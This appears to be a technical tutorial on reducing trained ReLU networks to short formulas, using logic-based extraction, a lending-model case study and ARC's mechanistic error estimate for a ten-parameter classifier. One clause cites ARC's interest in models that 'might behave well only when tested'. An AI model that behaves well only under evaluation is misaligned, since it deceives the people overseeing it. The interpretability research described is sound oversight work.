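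|---|---|---|
| delete a unit that is never on | its largest weighted input is at most 0 | the domain of the check |
| replace a unit that is always on by its weighted input | its smallest weighted input is at least 0 | the domain of the check |
| merge ReLU(z) and ReLU(λz) | λ is positive and the same for every weight and the bias | everywhere |
| combine ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) | every weight and the bias have exactly opposite values | everywhere |
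| rescale a unit by λ | λ is positive, and every outgoing weight is divided by λ | everywhere |
| join neighbouring regions | their affine maps are equal and the regions touch | the joined region |

**Units that are always off or always on.** For a first-layer unit with inputs between 0 and 1, the largest possible weighted input is the bias plus all the positive weights, and the smallest is the bias plus all the negative weights. The same calculation gives quick bounds for deeper layers, using the range of each earlier unit. These deeper bounds always hold, but they are often too wide because they treat the earlier units as independent.

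An example in Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Neural Networks by Many-Valued Logic*, amounts to this expression, with x and y between 0 and 1:

ReLU(ReLU(1 − 2x) + ReLU(x + y − 1) − 1)

Each inner unit can reach 1, so the quick upper bound on the outer unit's weighted input is 1, but the outer unit is never on anywhere in the square. If both inner units are on, its weighted input is y − x − 1, which is at most 0. If only one is on, it contributes at most 1, and subtracting 1 leaves at most 0. The whole expression is therefore zero on the square, although it equals 2 outside it, at x = −1 and y = 0. When the quick bounds don't settle whether a unit can turn on, a linear program can maximise its weighted input on each region separately. Staying off on all the training data does not prove that a unit is off for every allowed input.

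Two ReLU units in the same layer can be merged if multiplying one unit's weights and bias by the same positive number gives the other's. For example, 2ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(3x − 3) = 5ReLU(x − 1), but ReLU(3x − 2) could not be merged with them because its bias doesn't match. In a deep network, the merged unit needs a new outgoing weight to every unit it feeds. Training rarely produces exact multiples, and merging units that are only nearly alike is an approximation.

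Opposite units combine through two identities that hold for every z:

- ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z
- ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|

For any outgoing weights α and β, αReLU(z) + βReLU(−z) = (α + β)ReLU(z) − βz. Two units with pre-activations z and −z can therefore be written using at most one ReLU and a linear term.

Rescaling makes multiples easier to spot, for instance by dividing each unit's weights and bias by the size of its largest weight, but it does not shorten the formula by itself. Scaling by a power of two normally causes no rounding on a computer.

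**Regions with the same map** can be joined. Their coefficients and constants should be compared as exact fractions, since rounding can make equal maps look different. Maps with different coefficients can still be equal on the domain. For example, if three inputs are shares that always add up to 1, then x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is the same map as the constant 1. If the joined region is not convex, its condition needs an "or".

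These rules produce the one-line formula for the seven-unit network. Its first layer consists of two pairs of opposite units, so the weighted input u₁ becomes |a + 2b| + |a − 2b| − 2. For any p and q, |p| + |q| is the larger of |p + q| and |p − q|, so u₁ equals max(2|a|, 4|b|) − 2. Applying ReLU gives max(0, 2|a| − 2, 4|b| − 2).

The other two second-layer units have the form ReLU(ReLU(z) − 6). This equals ReLU(z − 6), because both are zero when z ≤ 6 and z − 6 otherwise. At a = 3, b = 2, the formula and the network both give 3 + 0 − 6 = −3, and the algebra proves that they agree over the whole plane. Replacing a by −a doesn't change the output, a symmetry that is easy to see in the formula but hard to find in the 13 entries.

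The step with ReLU(ReLU(z) − 6) involves two layers at once, which is sometimes unavoidable. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026) give the example ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which no sequence of single-layer identities can establish. They use a translation into logic to answer whether any finite set of rules is enough to get from a network to every other network that computes the same function.

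### Networks as formulas in many-valued logic

Łukasiewicz logic, whose truth values run from 0 to 1, has three basic operations:

- "not": ¬x = 1 − x
- "or": x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y)
- "and": x ⊙ y = max(0, x + y − 1)

When x and y are 0 or 1, these are the usual operations. McNaughton proved that such formulas can express exactly the continuous piecewise-linear functions that have inputs and outputs between 0 and 1 and whose pieces have integer coefficients. A ReLU network with integer weights and the same input and output ranges computes such a function.

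The 2024 algorithm by Zhang and Bölcskei finds the formula in three steps, illustrated here on the XOR network with both inputs between 0 and 1.

1. Replace each ReLU by clipped units σ(t) = min(1, max(0, t)). Since s is at most 2, ReLU(s) = σ(s) + σ(s − 1) and ReLU(s − 1) = σ(s − 1). The network becomes σ(s) − σ(s − 1).
2. Translate each clipped unit. Here σ(x₁ + x₂) is x₁ ⊕ x₂ and σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is x₁ ⊙ x₂. The output unit σ(p − q) is p ⊙ ¬q.
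3. Substitute the first-layer formulas into the output formula.

The result is (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊙ ¬(x₁ ⊙ x₂), or "x₁ or x₂, and not both", which is the textbook definition of XOR.

Larger weights need one more identity, σ(g + x₁) = (σ(g) ⊕ x₁) ⊙ σ(g + 1), which removes one copy of x₁ from the clipped unit each time it is applied. If the absolute values of a unit's weights add up to m, its formula can contain up to 2ᵐ − 1 occurrences of variables. Even in a favourable case, the formula may be hardly simpler than the unit, as when ReLU(6x − 5) becomes x ⊙ x ⊙ x ⊙ x ⊙ x ⊙ x.

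The formula's length also depends on which of several equivalent networks the algorithm starts from. For a tower of k XOR blocks, the algorithm produces a formula with exactly 4ᵏ occurrences of the variable. If it starts from the equivalent network with one hidden layer, the length grows doubly exponentially in k. So it is better to translate a deep network directly than to flatten it first.

Zhang and Bölcskei also tested the algorithm on random one-variable formulas with 4 to 14 occurrences of the variable, using 500 formulas for each length. They turned each formula into a deep network, then extracted a formula from the network. The extracted formulas were almost exactly as long as the originals and shorter than those from two older methods, which only work with one input. However, the networks were built from the formulas operation by operation, so each one already encoded a short formula.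 The test does not show that trained networks have equally short formulas.

#### Weights and ranges

Trained weights are not integers, so the algorithm has two extensions. The first handles fractions by adding division by whole numbers to the logic and splitting each clipped unit into as many integer units as the common denominator of its weights and bias. This is impractical with ordinary stored weights, because even the 32-bit number closest to 0.37 has a denominator of over eight million. The second extension handles real weights without the split, by adding multiplication by any constant between 0 and 1 and removing a coefficient in portions of at most 1.

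The restriction on outputs matters for classifiers because a logit difference has to be negative for one of the classes. At a workshop in July 2026, Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen presented *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas*, which covers ReLU networks with rational weights and values of any size. They choose k large enough for the values to lie between −k and k, then map that interval linearly onto the interval from 0 to 1. A logit difference of zero then corresponds to a truth value of ½, so comparing the formula's value with ½ gives the class. Their translation uses an extension of Łukasiewicz logic with a constant for every fraction between 0 and 1.

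#### When two networks compute the same function

The 2026 paper by Zhang and Bölcskei uses the translation to show that a finite set of rules is enough to turn one network into any other that computes the same function. Their method extracts a formula from a network, rewrites it with the axioms of Łukasiewicz logic, and builds a network from the new formula. Chang proved that if two formulas have the same truth value at every input, finitely many applications of the axioms turn one into the other. The extraction and construction steps extend this result to networks.

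For example, the expression that was zero on the square corresponds to (¬x ⊙ ¬x) ⊙ (x ⊙ y). Regrouping the terms puts ¬x next to x, and ¬x ⊙ x = 0 by an axiom. Since "and" with 0 gives 0, the whole formula simplifies to 0 without any calculation of bounds.

The main theorem covers networks with integer weights and values between 0 and 1. It excludes networks with units that are never on, always on or duplicates of another unit in the same layer, so these units have to be simplified away before the theorem applies. Extra axioms for division and multiplication extend the theorem to rational and real weights.

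The theorem guarantees that a sequence of rewriting steps exists, but it doesn't limit the number of steps or show how to find the shortest formula. In practice, it is more a reason to trust algebraic simplification than a replacement for the rules in the table.

Zhang and Bölcskei also treat domains that contain only evenly spaced values, such as 0 and 1. Fewer inputs have to match, so more rewrites are valid. On the four corners, the XOR function equals |x₁ − x₂|, which is shorter than any of the five forms above. But at x₁ = x₂ = ½, XOR gives 1 and |x₁ − x₂| gives 0.

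### The home-lending study of 2020

*The Self-Simplifying Machine* (Knauth, 2020) describes a bank's early attempt to shorten a trained classifier this way. The classifier predicted which borrowers would default, using a Wells Fargo dataset of a million home loans with 55 predictors, such as credit score and unemployment rate. About 1% of the loans defaulted, so Knauth sampled an equal number of the others. The network had three hidden layers of ten units each and used 202 activation patterns.

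Knauth wanted a single hidden layer because each unit in it has one fixed boundary. "Flattening" turns each region's affine map into a hidden unit, leaving out constant maps, and then fits new output weights to the training data by logistic regression. This gave 201 units. Knauth then repeatedly removed the unit with the smallest output weight and refitted the output layer, until very few units were left.

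| network | test accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| original, 10-10-10 | 75.3% | 0.847 |
| flattened, 201 units | 76.6% | 0.846 |
| 17 units | 76.8% | 0.846 |
| 3 units | 76.0% | 0.843 |
| 2 units | 75.9% | 0.843 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulting loan gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-defaulting one.

Two units did about as well as thirty on the lending problem, but these steps do not preserve the function. The rise in accuracy from 75.3% to 76.6% means that flattening alone changed the prediction for at least 1.3% of the test loans. Knauth also flattened networks that already had only one hidden layer, where an exact method would have had nothing to change. For those with two units, trained to tell even from odd handwritten digits, mean accuracy fell from 89.1% to 87.8%.

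Accuracy measures how often each network correctly predicts what borrowers did, not how often it agrees with the original network. The original and the two-unit version are each wrong on about a quarter of the loans. They could disagree on as many as 49% of the loans if they were wrong on different ones.

Knauth printed the two-unit network as a list of two regions, with 55 coefficients in every inequality and affine map. Solving the printed equations for the output weights gives a much shorter version:

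z = 5.50ReLU(u₁) − 3.78ReLU(u₂) − 0.56

A positive z predicts default, and u₁ and u₂ are affine maps of the 55 predictors. The formula still has 115 numbers, 112 of them in u₁ and u₂.

Replacing ReLU(u₂) by u₂ shortens the formula further and changes nothing for the loans in the data, because the second unit is on in both of the regions that Knauth found there. The replacement may not be exact for every loan the formula might have to score. Knauth gives the range of the scaled predictors as −1 to 1, and if they can take any combination of values in that range, u₂ can fall to about −4.1, where ReLU(u₂) is 0.

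## A worked case: a trained classifier with ten parameters

Reducing Knauth's home-lending network to a short formula changed the function it computed. The smallest of the three networks that ARC analyses in its write-up of *AlgZoo*, its collection of small trained models, can be reduced exactly. It has ten parameters, and algebra alone turns it into a one-line formula. The formula shows which inputs the network gets wrong, and one can use it to calculate the error rate without running the network.

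### The network and its task

The network belongs to a family that ARC trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. This one takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is the smaller one. The network has one logit for each position, and the logit for position 1 should be larger when x₁ is less than x₀. ARC tests it on pairs of numbers drawn independently from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and it picks the wrong position for about one pair in 13,000.

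The classifier is a recurrent network, so it takes in the sequence one number at a time and updates its two hidden units with the same weights at every step. Both units start at zero, and neither has a bias. At each step, the new number is multiplied by a unit's input weight and added to the previous values of both units, each multiplied by its own recurrent weight. Applying ReLU to this sum gives the unit's new value. After the second step, four output weights turn the two hidden values into two logits. The ten parameters are therefore two input weights, four recurrent weights and four output weights.

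Written out step by step, the classifier is an ordinary ReLU network with two hidden layers of two units each, except that x₁ enters at the second layer and both layers use the same input weights. The methods of the previous two sections therefore apply unchanged.

### Making the input weights +1 and −1

ARC first applies the rescaling rule from the previous section to give both input weights an absolute value of 1. In the trained network, one is positive and the other negative, so they become +1 and −1.

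In a recurrent network, a recurrent weight leaves one unit and enters another, so both units' factors apply to it. Suppose the input weights were 2 and −0.5 (made-up values). Dividing the first unit's values by 2 and the second's by 0.5 has these effects:

- the weight from the second unit to the first shrinks to a quarter of its size
- the weight from the first unit to the second becomes four times as large
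- each unit's weight to itself stays the same, because the unit's own factor enters once each way and cancels
- the first unit's output weights double and the second's halve

The logits are the same as before at every input. After this step, ARC reports the range in which each remaining weight lies. The recurrent matrix has the form

(−a, b; c, −d), with a and d in (0, 1] and b and c at least 1.

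The first row holds the weights into the first unit, and the second row holds the weights into the second unit. Each unit therefore suppresses itself by a factor of at most 1 and excites the other by a factor of at least 1. The first unit raises the logit of position 0 and lowers the logit of position 1, and the second unit does the reverse.

ARC's write-up gives only these ranges, though anyone can load the trained weights from its code. The ranges are enough to derive the formula.

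### From the weights to one line

ARC describes the network's linear pieces in a diagram but does not give a closed formula. The formula below follows from the published weight ranges.

Call the two hidden values p₁ and q₁ after the first step, and p₂ and q₂ after the second:

- p₁ = ReLU(x₀), q₁ = ReLU(−x₀)
- p₂ = ReLU(x₁ − ap₁ + bq₁)
- q₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + cp₁ − dq₁)

After the first step, one unit holds |x₀| and the other holds zero, and the sign of x₀ determines which is which. The sum −ap₁ + bq₁ is −ax₀ when x₀ is positive and −bx₀ when it is negative. Because a ≤ b, both cases equal −min(ax₀, bx₀). Similarly, cp₁ − dq₁ is cx₀ when x₀ is positive and dx₀ when it is negative, which equals max(cx₀, dx₀) because c ≥ d.

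Now take the logit of position 1 minus the logit of position 0 and call it D. The first unit's contribution to D is negative and the second's is positive. Let u be the first unit's output weight for position 0 minus its output weight for position 1, and let v be the second unit's output weight for position 1 minus its output weight for position 0. Both are above zero, and D = vq₂ − up₂. Substituting p₂ and q₂ gives

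**D = v ReLU(max(cx₀, dx₀) − x₁) − u ReLU(x₁ − min(ax₀, bx₀))**

This formula is exact for all real x₀ and x₁. It contains six numbers (a, b, c, d, u and v) in place of the network's ten parameters. Rescaling removed two by fixing the sizes of the input weights. Taking the logit difference removed two more, because the four output weights enter D only through u and v. The difference determines the probabilities but not the separate logits.

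### The six pieces

Two hidden units over two steps have four on/off states, so there are 16 conceivable activation patterns, but only six occupy any area. The sign of x₀ determines which units are on at the first step, which leaves two possibilities. At the second step, the two units can't both be off in the interior of a region, because their weighted inputs add up to max(cx₀, dx₀) − min(ax₀, bx₀), which is never negative within the weight ranges. That leaves three possibilities for each sign of x₀.

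The numerical example uses u = v = 1, a = d = 0.5 and b = c = 1.5. These are convenient values within ARC's ranges, not the trained weights. The last two columns of the table give one input in each piece and the value of D there.

| region | on at step 2 | D | example (x₀, x₁) | D at the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ > 0, x₁ ≤ ax₀ | second unit | vcx₀ − vx₁ | (1, 0) | 1.5 |
| x₀ > 0, ax₀ < x₁ < cx₀ | both | (ua + vc)x₀ − (u + v)x₁ | (1, 0.8) | 0.4 |
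| x₀ > 0, x₁ ≥ cx₀ | first unit | uax₀ − ux₁ | (1, 2) | −1.5 |
| x₀ < 0, x₁ ≥ dx₀ | first unit | ubx₀ − ux₁ | (−1, 0) | −1.5 |
| x₀ < 0, bx₀ < x₁ < dx₀ | both | (ub + vd)x₀ − (u + v)x₁ | (−1, −0.8) | −0.4 |
| x₀ < 0, x₁ ≤ bx₀ | second unit | vdx₀ − vx₁ | (−1, −2) | 1.5 |

The neighbouring pieces agree at x₀ = 0, so the table needs no extra row. If some weights equal 1, a piece can vanish or merge with its neighbour.

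Running the network at (1, 0.8) confirms the second row. After the first step, the hidden values are 1 and 0. The recurrent weights turn these into −0.5 and 1.5. The second input adds 0.8 and −0.8, giving new hidden values of 0.3 and 0.7, so D is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

D is positive in the first, second and last examples, which are the three where x₁ is the smaller input, so the network is right at all six points. All six pieces are wedges with their tips at the origin because the network has no biases. Doubling both inputs therefore doubles D and doesn't change the activation pattern.

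### Where the mistakes are

The classifier makes no mistakes in the four outer pieces, where only one unit is on at the second step. In the first row of the table, x₁ is at most ax₀ and a is at most 1, so x₁ can't exceed x₀. D is vcx₀ − vx₁, and because c is at least 1, this is positive whenever x₁ is less than x₀. The other three rows work the same way, and the argument uses only the ranges of a, b, c and d.

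All the mistakes therefore lie in the two middle wedges, which contain the line x₀ = x₁. For positive x₀, D changes sign where (ua + vc)x₀ = (u + v)x₁, or x₁ = r₊x₀ with

r₊ = (ua + vc)/(u + v)

For negative x₀ it changes sign at x₁ = r₋x₀, with

r₋ = (ub + vd)/(u + v)

A perfect classifier would change sign at x₁ = x₀ on both sides, so both ratios would have to be 1, which means that ua + vc and ub + vd would both have to equal u + v. The first condition is equivalent to u(1 − a) = v(c − 1). When both inputs are the same positive number t, the first unit ends at (1 − a)t and the second at (c − 1)t, so under this condition their contributions to D cancel, as they should at a tie.

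The example weights satisfy both conditions, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Raising c from 1.5 to 1.6 violates the first, because ua + vc becomes 2.1 and r₊ becomes 1.05. At (1, 1.02) the network gives D = 0.58 − 0.52 = 0.06, so it picks position 1 although x₀ is smaller. It makes the same mistake whenever x₀ is positive and x₁ is up to 5% larger. Nothing changes for negative x₀, because c has no effect there.

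The predicted class thus depends on two numbers instead of six. The sign of D is always the sign of

r₊ReLU(x₀) − r₋ReLU(−x₀) − x₁

This shorter formula is argmax equivalent to the network, but its values generally differ from D.

#### Recovering 1 in 13,000

ARC found that the two coefficients in each middle piece of the trained network agree to within about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹), so r₊ and r₋ each differ from 1 by roughly 0.0005.

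For two independent standard normal inputs, every direction from the origin is equally likely. The chance of landing in a wedge is its angle divided by the full circle, 2π. The line x₁ = x₀ makes an angle of π/4 with the x₀ axis and the decision boundary makes an angle of arctan r₊, so the exact error rate is

(|arctan r₊ − π/4| + |arctan r₋ − π/4|) / 2π

Near 1, the arctangent changes half as fast as its argument, so a mismatch of 1/2¹¹ produces a wedge of 1/2¹² radians. There is one wedge for each sign of x₀, and together they cover 1/2¹¹ radians. Dividing by 2π gives 1/(2π × 2,048), or 1 in 12,868. This is ARC's figure of about 1 in 13,000, which ARC says is very close to the error rate measured by running the network.

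With c = 1.6 in the numerical example, only one wedge is wrong. Its angle is about 0.0244 radians, so the error rate is 0.39%, or 1 in 258.

The wedges depend only on the network, so the error rate could be different if the inputs didn't come from a normal distribution. If both ratios are within 1/2¹¹ of 1, the network makes no mistake on any pair of different whole numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, because two such numbers with the same sign differ by at least one part in a thousand. On pairs that differ by less than the mismatch, the network would be wrong about half the time if either number is equally likely to be the larger. Rounding can't be the main source of the errors on ordinary inputs, because the relative rounding error in one 32-bit operation is at most about 1 in 2²⁴, some 8,000 times smaller than the mismatch.

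### A version with no mistakes

ARC used the analysis to set the weights by hand. The input weights stay at +1 and −1, all four recurrent weights have size 1, and so do all four output weights, with the signs as in the trained network. Then a = b = c = d = 1 and u = v = 2. Both max(x₀, x₀) and min(x₀, x₀) are simply x₀, so the formula becomes

D = 2ReLU(x₀ − x₁) − 2ReLU(x₁ − x₀) = 2(x₀ − x₁)

by the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. The middle wedges have closed up and the outer pieces have merged. The network still has four activation regions with area, but only one linear piece, and its accuracy is exactly 100%.

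Other weights also give perfect accuracy, because two equations don't determine six unknowns. The example with a = d = 0.5 and b = c = 1.5 is just as accurate, but its logit difference is not 2(x₀ − x₁) everywhere. At (1, 0) it is 1.5 instead of 2, and it matches the hand-set network's only in the middle wedges. The two networks assign the same label at every point, so a person who saw only the labels couldn't tell them apart.

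### An accuracy estimate without samples

ARC calls a calculation like the one above a mechanistic estimate. In such an estimate, we deduce how well a model performs from its structure, whereas in sampling we infer it from examples and assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

An extreme case adapted from ARC's *Competing with sampling* shows the difference most clearly. A network takes 20-bit inputs, and a crude analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0. Someone runs it on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling therefore gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator updates only those hundred inputs out of 1,048,576 and keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest, which gives an average of about 0.0001. It may give 1 only with an explanation of why the output should always be 1. ARC uses this stricter standard because it is interested in failures too rare to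 appear in any sample, and in models that might behave well only when tested, though the standard looks perverse if the aim is a quick guess at the average.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". A more recent essay by an ARC researcher describes the rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, in the whole model or any part of it. The rule still allows random choices, such as which parts of a model to examine first.

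For the ten-parameter network, the formula gives the error rate from two ratios and two arctangents, which takes far less computation than sampling. If the true error rate is p, the estimate from N random pairs has a mean squared error of p(1 − p)/N. When p is 1 in 13,000, a sample of 13,000 pairs contains one mistake on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none. Estimating p to within 10% takes about 1.3 million pairs.

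This comparison leaves out the work of finding the formula, as does ARC's general conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Under that conjecture, every architecture has a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation, provided it is given a suitable explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the model's size. A second version of the conjecture includes the search for the explanation, which may take at most about as long as training the model did.

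So far the best evidence for the principle comes from networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) starts with normally distributed inputs and follows their statistics through the layers to estimate the average output. Its theorem holds on average over random weights, as the layers become infinitely wide. A trained network with two hidden units is very far from that setting. ARC also expects recurrent networks to be much harder, even with random weights, because reusing the same weights at every step lets structure build up.

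### Counting surprise in bits

An accurate estimate need not be a good explanation. A table with the right answer for every input would predict the accuracy perfectly and explain nothing. To measure how much an explanation explains, ARC uses what it calls surprise accounting, which it sets out in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

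Both terms are in bits. A fact that had one chance in two of being true counts as one bit, and a fact with one chance in 2ᵏ counts as k bits. The first term covers everything in the explanation that happened to be true, and the second covers whatever is still unlikely once the explanation is known.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It outputs "true" for all 256 input combinations. With no explanation, each output counts as a coin flip that came up "true", which contributes one bit, for a total of 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds one bit, but an OR gate gives "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs, so each output now contributes only 0.415 bits and the total falls to about 107. A full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other half, and "A or not A" is always true. Checking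 this takes 23 yes-or-no observations about the gates, after which the outputs are no longer surprising, so the total is 23 bits.

ARC does the same for the ten-parameter network:

| what ARC checked | bits |
|---|---|
| the signs of all ten parameters, and whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| which of the two coefficients is larger in each of the four outer pieces | 4 |
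| that the two coefficients agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in each of the two middle pieces | 22 |
| total | 40 |

The rescaling adds no surprise, because it works for any weights. Deriving the form of the pieces also adds none once the signs and sizes are known. The remaining surprise is close to zero, because the calculated error rate is essentially the same as the measured one.

The formula for D suggests that ARC counted four of these bits twice. In the four outer pieces, the ratio of the x₀ coefficient to the x₁ coefficient is c, a, b and d, in the order of the table of pieces. Which coefficient is larger therefore depends on whether the recurrent weight is larger than 1, which the first row already covers. Counting these bits once would bring the total down to about 36 bits. ARC calls its own total approximate, so the difference matters little.

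The number to which the total is compared matters more. ARC considers a model fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the amount of optimisation that went into selecting the model, also in bits. ARC knows that amount for the circuit, which it built, but has to estimate it for a trained network. It argues that training probably had to make the coefficients in the middle pieces nearly equal, so that 40 bits is a plausible match, and it describes itself as relatively comfortable with the claim of full understanding. That judgement is reasonable, but it relies on an estimate rather than a measurement. The total also depends on what one regards as random beforehand. For instance, counting one bit for a sign assumes that plus and minus were equally likely.

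### Why a longer list would not count

ARC calls this analysis "brute force". It went through the linear pieces one at a time, after some preparation to reduce the number of checks. That is acceptable with six pieces, but for a much deeper network, ARC would not accept even a complete and correct list of pieces as understanding.

The number of bits needed to store the weights is an upper limit on the optimisation that went into them, since training can't select more finely than the weights can record. For ten 32-bit weights, this limit is 320 bits, well above 40. A deeper network has more weights, but its number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth. If checking each piece takes even one bit, checking the whole list soon takes more bits than storing the weights.

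In the tower of XOR blocks from the earlier sections, each block adds about six weights and biases, or 192 bits, and doubles the number of pieces. With 11 blocks there are 2,048 pieces and about 2,112 bits of weights. With 12 there are 4,096 pieces and about 2,304 bits, and from then on the list of pieces is a longer description than the weights. The tower is still easy to explain, because every block folds its input range in half. This explanation barely grows with the number of blocks.

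ARC accepts a list, even a lookup table, if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. The objection to a long list is that it leaves every piece as a separate coincidence, when a few facts about the weights may account for most of them. A list also becomes impractical for estimating accuracy, because the number of pieces grows exponentially and working through them soon takes longer than sampling to a comparable precision.

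In ARC's family of networks, a longer sequence makes the network deeper. A network with d hidden units and n numbers to compare has d + d² + nd parameters. Each additional number adds d on/off states, and the only new parameters are d output weights. ARC considered the brute-force approach inadequate even for its 32-parameter network, which has four hidden units and three inputs. It reduced the number of checks by treating nearly symmetrical parts of the network as exactly symmetrical.

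## Reducing the formula to a few variables by averaging and approximation

If a network's output depends on 55 inputs, every exact formula for it contains all 55. Joining pieces and merging units can shorten the formula, but neither can remove an input that affects the output. A formula in two or three variables will therefore differ from the network somewhere, and anyone who uses it needs to know where and by how much.

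Most of these errors can be bounded because ReLU(p) and ReLU(q) are never further apart than p and q. If a simplification shifts a unit's weighted input by at most δ, and the unit's output weight is v, the logit difference changes by at most |v|δ. With several units the bounds add up, and in a deeper network they are also multiplied by the sizes of the later weights. The resulting bound holds at every input, but it is often far too large because it assumes that errors never cancel.

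### Fixing an input or averaging over it

The quickest way to remove an input is to fix it at its mean. For example, if z is standard normal, replacing it with its mean of 0 reduces the unit ReLU(x + z) to ReLU(x), a formula in x alone.

Averaging the unit's output over z gives a different function, because averaging and ReLU do not commute. Let φ be the standard normal density and Φ(x) the probability that a standard normal number is below x. The unit is on when z is greater than −x, which has probability Φ(x), so the x in the sum contributes xΦ(x). The z contributes the integral of zφ(z) from −x upwards, which works out to φ(x). The average is therefore

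xΦ(x) + φ(x)

If z is instead +1 or −1 equally often, the average is ½ReLU(x + 1) + ½ReLU(x − 1).

| x | z fixed at its mean | average, z normal | average, z = ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.008 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.083 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.399 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.083 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.008 | 2 |

The last column is still piecewise linear, but it has kinks at x = −1 and x = 1 instead of a single kink at 0. It is 0 up to x = −1, rises with slope ½ until x = 1, and equals x from there on. The normal average has no kinks, so it is not piecewise linear. Each value that z can take adds at most one kink per unit, so an average over a dataset of 1,000 records is still piecewise linear, though with up to 1,000 kinks per unit it will look smooth.

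A unit's average output is never below its output at the mean input, because ReLU is convex. If the weighted input is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ, the average output is mΦ(m/σ) + σφ(m/σ). This exceeds ReLU(m) by at most 0.399σ, and by less than 0.01σ when m is at least two standard deviations from zero. So fixing inputs at their means mostly distorts the units that are sometimes on and sometimes off.

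If z is independent of x, averaging the output over z gives the function of x with the smallest mean squared error, but that error can still be large. At x = 0, the unit's output is ReLU(z), and the root-mean-square error is 0.71 with z fixed at its mean and 0.58 with the average. Averaging removes the bias, but the formula still doesn't account for variation in z.

It can also make the predicted class worse. Suppose the logit difference is ReLU(x + z) − 0.3. At x = 0 the averaged formula gives 0.399 − 0.3, which is positive, but the network's logit difference is positive only when z is above 0.3, or 38% of the time. Fixing z at 0 gives −0.3 and matches the network in the other 62% of cases. Whenever the logit difference never falls as z rises, inserting the median of z gives the more common class. (Here the median and the mean are the same.)

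Averaging can completely hide an input's effect in the XOR network. Suppose x₂ is 0 or 1 equally often, and we average over it while keeping x₁ as a variable between 0 and 1. The network's output is x₁ when x₂ = 0 and 1 − x₁ when x₂ = 1, so the average is ½ for every x₁. In a plot of this average, x₁ would appear to have no influence, although changing it from 0 to 1 always flips the class. Fixing x₂ at ½ is also misleading, because it produces a tent-shaped graph with its peak at x₁ = ½, which resembles neither of the two lines.

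Averaging over all values of a removed input assumes that it is independent of the inputs we keep. If z always equals −x in the data, ReLU(x + z) is always 0, but averaging over all values of z for each x still gives a positive number. In that case, we should average only over the values of z that occur with the given x.

### Averages through several layers

In a deeper network, each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so replacing inputs with their means causes an error at every layer. For example, let h = ReLU(z), where z is standard normal. The mean of h is 0.399, and substituting it for h in ReLU(h − 0.5) gives ReLU(−0.101) = 0. The true average of ReLU(h − 0.5) is 0.198, which we can calculate exactly because ReLU(ReLU(z) − 0.5) equals ReLU(z − 0.5).

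A better approximation also uses the standard deviation of h, which is 0.584, and treats h as normally distributed. The formula for a normal weighted input then gives 0.186. This is about 6% too low because h is exactly zero half of the time, so it is not normal.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* extends this idea to whole networks. Its method tracks the means and covariances of the units in each layer, and optionally higher-order statistics called cumulants, which are zero for a normal distribution and so measure how far the units' distribution is from normal. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes these statistics in a known way. The method approximates each activation function by the first terms of a series of polynomials. For random ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of the method had a smaller error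 than sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The theorem behind the method covers polynomial activation functions, so the evidence for ReLU is experimental.

Depth makes the approximations worse. ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge asked entrants to estimate the average outputs of random networks with 32 layers of 256 units. jamesrahenry, who finished 133rd of 311, reviewed the entrants' write-ups in *Predicting a network without running*. Layer-by-layer formulas lost to well-designed sampling in the first phase. One team found that the standard formula method would have placed only about fifth even with the true value of every quantity it approximates. Two teams found by trial and error that multiplying the final estimate by roughly 0.992 reduced the error threefold, but nobody has been able to derive that number. The improvement suggests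 that part of the error is a consistent bias that builds up over the layers.

These methods estimate a single number for each output. To get a formula in x, one would hold x fixed and apply the same calculation to the remaining inputs. Wide random networks suit these methods because each weighted input is a sum of many small terms and is therefore approximately normally distributed.

### Merging inputs, rounding weights and dropping connections

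Sometimes one combination of inputs can replace several. In the XOR network this is exact, since both units use only the sum s = x₁ + x₂. Suppose the second unit had slightly different weights:

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2ReLU(x₁ + 0.9x₂ − 1)

Using s in both units changes the second unit's weighted input by 0.1x₂. For inputs between 0 and 1, the output error is at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. It reaches this maximum at (1, 1), where the network gives 0.2 and the shorter formula gives 0. With the threshold at ½, all four corners keep their class, but (0.55, 1) changes class because the network gives 0.65 and the formula gives 0.45. The same method works for any projection (a fixed weighted sum of the inputs). A projection can also prepare the data for an expression search.

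Averaging nearly equal weights can leave the formula unchanged or cause a large error, depending on the signs of the output weights. In ReLU(1.02x) + ReLU(0.98x), replacing both weights with 1 changes nothing, since both versions equal 2ReLU(x). In ReLU(1.02x) − ReLU(0.98x), the same replacement turns 0.04ReLU(x) into zero, an error of 4 at x = 100. Averaging nearly equal biases is safer when the slopes are the same. For example, ReLU(x + 0.02) + ReLU(x − 0.02) differs from 2ReLU(x) only between −0.02 and 0.02, and by at most 0.02.

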